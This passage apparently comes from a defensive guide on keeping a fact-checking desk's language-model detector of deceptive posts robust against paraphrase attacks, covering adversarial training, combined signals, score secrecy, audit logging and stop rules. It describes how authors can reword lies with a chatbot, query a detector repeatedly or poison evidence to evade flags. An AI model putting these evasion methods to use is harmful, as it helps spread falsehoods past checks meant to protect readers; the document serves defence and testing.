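Developers can add reworded texts to the detector's training data, which seems to help even against kinds of rewriting not used in training. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, a model trained on articles with an altered emotional tone also appeared to do better on articles rewritten in another publisher's style.

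*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) suggests that the rewriting used in training need not be elaborate. It studies a related task, detecting how much a person and an AI each contributed to a text. Detectors trained only on unaltered texts did much worse on paraphrased ones. Training on texts paraphrased once largely fixed this, and training on texts paraphrased twice added little more.

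*RADAR* (2026) extends the idea by repeating it in rounds. In each round, one model alters facts in real news to create fake stories, using the detector's confidence and its own earlier successes to improve its rewriting, and the detector then trains on the results. Detection generally improved from round to round, and there was some initial evidence that it also improved against an attacker not used in training.

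Pfründer and colleagues found that simple classifiers could tell original stories from reworded ones with about 80% accuracy, so a detector that saw rewording only in lies during training could learn to treat rewording itself as a sign of deception. It could then flag honest people who had asked a chatbot to tidy their posts. The training data should therefore also include reworded truthful posts.

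For the same reason, a classifier that looks for rewording would make a poor second detector. The better of the two at recognising originals still mistook 19% of them for reworded texts. At that rate, it would raise about 1,860 false alarms a day on the desk's truthful posts.

### Combining signals and normalising text

A combination of weak signals can do better than any of them alone. Qazi and colleagues tested the parts of their filter for planted evidence separately. Comparing meanings caught 57% to 78% of the false sentences, while comparing vocabulary caught only 17% to 27%, fewer than deleting half the sentences at random would catch. Together they caught 70% to 86%, so a developer who had tested the vocabulary comparison only by itself would have discarded a useful signal.

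Combining similar detectors may help much less than combining different kinds, because similar ones can miss the same cases. A claim matcher or an evidence checker complements a wording classifier better than a second wording classifier does.

Normalising text means converting it to a standard form before the detector reads it. Simple rules can replace look-alike letters, remove invisible characters and correct odd spacing. These rules need little computation and do little harm, but they don't affect a fluent paraphrase.

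Having a language model rewrite every post in plain prose is riskier. Even an ordinary paraphrase can get a lie past a wording classifier, so the desk's own rewriting could hide lies from it. Rewriting may suit evidence checkers better, because turning an informal post back into a plain claim might help them find evidence. The desk should use the rewritten version only for searching and show reviewers the original.

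### Do the defences survive an informed opponent?

Liu and colleagues found defences against only 13 of the 53 attacks in their 2025 survey. Those defences covered 10 of the 38 attacks on claims and 2 of the 13 on evidence. The survey reports these gains, among others:

| Defence | Weakness it addresses | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracting what a model would predict from the claim alone | Claims that exploit patterns in the training data | About 10 points of accuracy |
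| Giving less weight to training examples whose wording gives away the label | Pairs of claims and evidence that break those patterns | From 3.3 to more than 7.5 points of accuracy |
| Extra training on altered examples | Evidence with important details left out | Up to 16.8 points of macro-F1 |

These gains recover only part of the lost accuracy. The pairs in the second row had cut accuracy by more than 20 points, so a gain of 7.5 points recovers roughly a third of the loss.

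The survey's discussion of the defences mentions no retest against an attacker who knew about them. Aldahoul and Zaki fixed their transformations in advance, so no attacker adapted to their system, and the attacker in the test by Qazi and colleagues did not know about the filter. *RADAR* comes closest to such a test because its attacker learns from the detector between rounds, but a fact-checking desk would still want a new attacker to test the finished version.

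A defence can perform well until somebody tries to get round it. RAGDefender, for example, caught far fewer false sentences than expected from its developers' figures, even though the attacker in that test wasn't targeting it. In its safety case, the desk should count only the gain that remains after testers who know how the defence works have tried to defeat it.

### Feedback, records and retests

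The desk should not show outsiders its detector's scores. If authors reworded their lies as well as the language model did in the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, about 145 of the 160 lies that the detector normally flags would get through with up to ten scored attempts, compared with about 86 on the first attempt. Withholding the scores would help, but more than half of those lies would still go undetected.

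A public "check this text" page that runs the desk's own detector would reveal its scores, as would partner accounts with unlimited queries. Even a yes-or-no result helps an author reword a post to evade the detector if they can query it often enough. If the desk wants to offer a public tool, it should use a different model and limit queries. Authors whose posts the desk rates false are still entitled to an explanation, which can give the evidence without the score.

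For every post, flagged or not, the desk should record:

- the text, the score, the threshold and the detector's version
- the route by which it reached a reviewer, if it did
- each reader's verdict and sources, and any later correction

Records of unflagged posts are especially useful after an audit finds a missed lie, because staff can search them for the same claim in other wordings. If the desk offers a public tool, its query log may also show someone repeatedly submitting the same text with small changes.

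Any change to the detector, the search model or the evidence sources requires a new test before the new version takes over. In the study by Aldahoul and Zaki, switching search models lowered the share of true headlines that the system correctly passed from 95% to 79% when the headlines had been expanded into long articles. The share of false headlines it caught hardly changed, so a test on false items alone would not have revealed the problem.

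The desk should run the old and new versions of the detector on the same posts, with rewordings from earlier tests and fresh ones aimed at the new version. It should keep the old version if the new one misses noticeably more lies in either set. Some rewordings have to stay out of the training data permanently, or the test will gradually come to measure what the detector has memorized.

### When to stop relying on flags

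The desk should decide before an attack what result will make it stop relying on its flags. Afterwards, people who chose or paid for the detector will find reasons to wait another week. For the imaginary desk, with accurate auditors, the rule might be:

| Result of the weekly audit | What the desk does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 deceptive posts in 500 | Continues as normal |
| 5 or 6 | Checks another 500 at once, and treats 11 or more in the combined 1,000 as an alarm |
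| 7 or more | Tells the editor, withdraws the recall figure from the safety case, and moves review time to other routes |
| 7 or more, with the whole interval for recall below 24% | Also stops choosing posts by score |

The 24% in the last row is the detector's false-positive rate. If recall falls below it, the detector flags deceptive posts less often than truthful ones, and reviewers would find more deceptive posts by choosing the same number at random. The desk reaches this point when authors reword about 79% of deceptive posts. If they reword all of them, the 2,370 flagged posts contain 18 deceptive ones, while 2,370 random posts would contain about 47. If they reword only half, the flagged posts are still worth reviewing, with 89 deceptive posts among 2,441, compared with about 49 in a random selection of the same size.

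Once the desk stops using scores, it still has 209 hours of review time a day. It should spend most of them on posts with wide reach, posts on topics where a lie could do serious harm, and readers' tips, and keep some for a random sample. During this period, the desk should not clear a post because it has a low score. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* similarly advises against using a language model's confidence to make decisions about text that somebody may have restyled.

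The editor should also tell anyone who relies on the safety case, such as a funder or a platform, that its claim about missed posts no longer holds. Reviewers can keep publishing verdicts they have checked against sources, because a drop in the detector's recall doesn't make those verdicts wrong.

Meanwhile, the detector can keep running in the background so that the audits continue. Before the desk relies on it again, it should pass the rewording test, including the wordings found in the audit, and then two weekly audits in a row with fewer than 5 deceptive posts in each. A fully recovered detector would pass both audits about 75% of the time. If half the lies were still being reworded and the detector were no better at catching them than before, it would pass both about 2% of the time.
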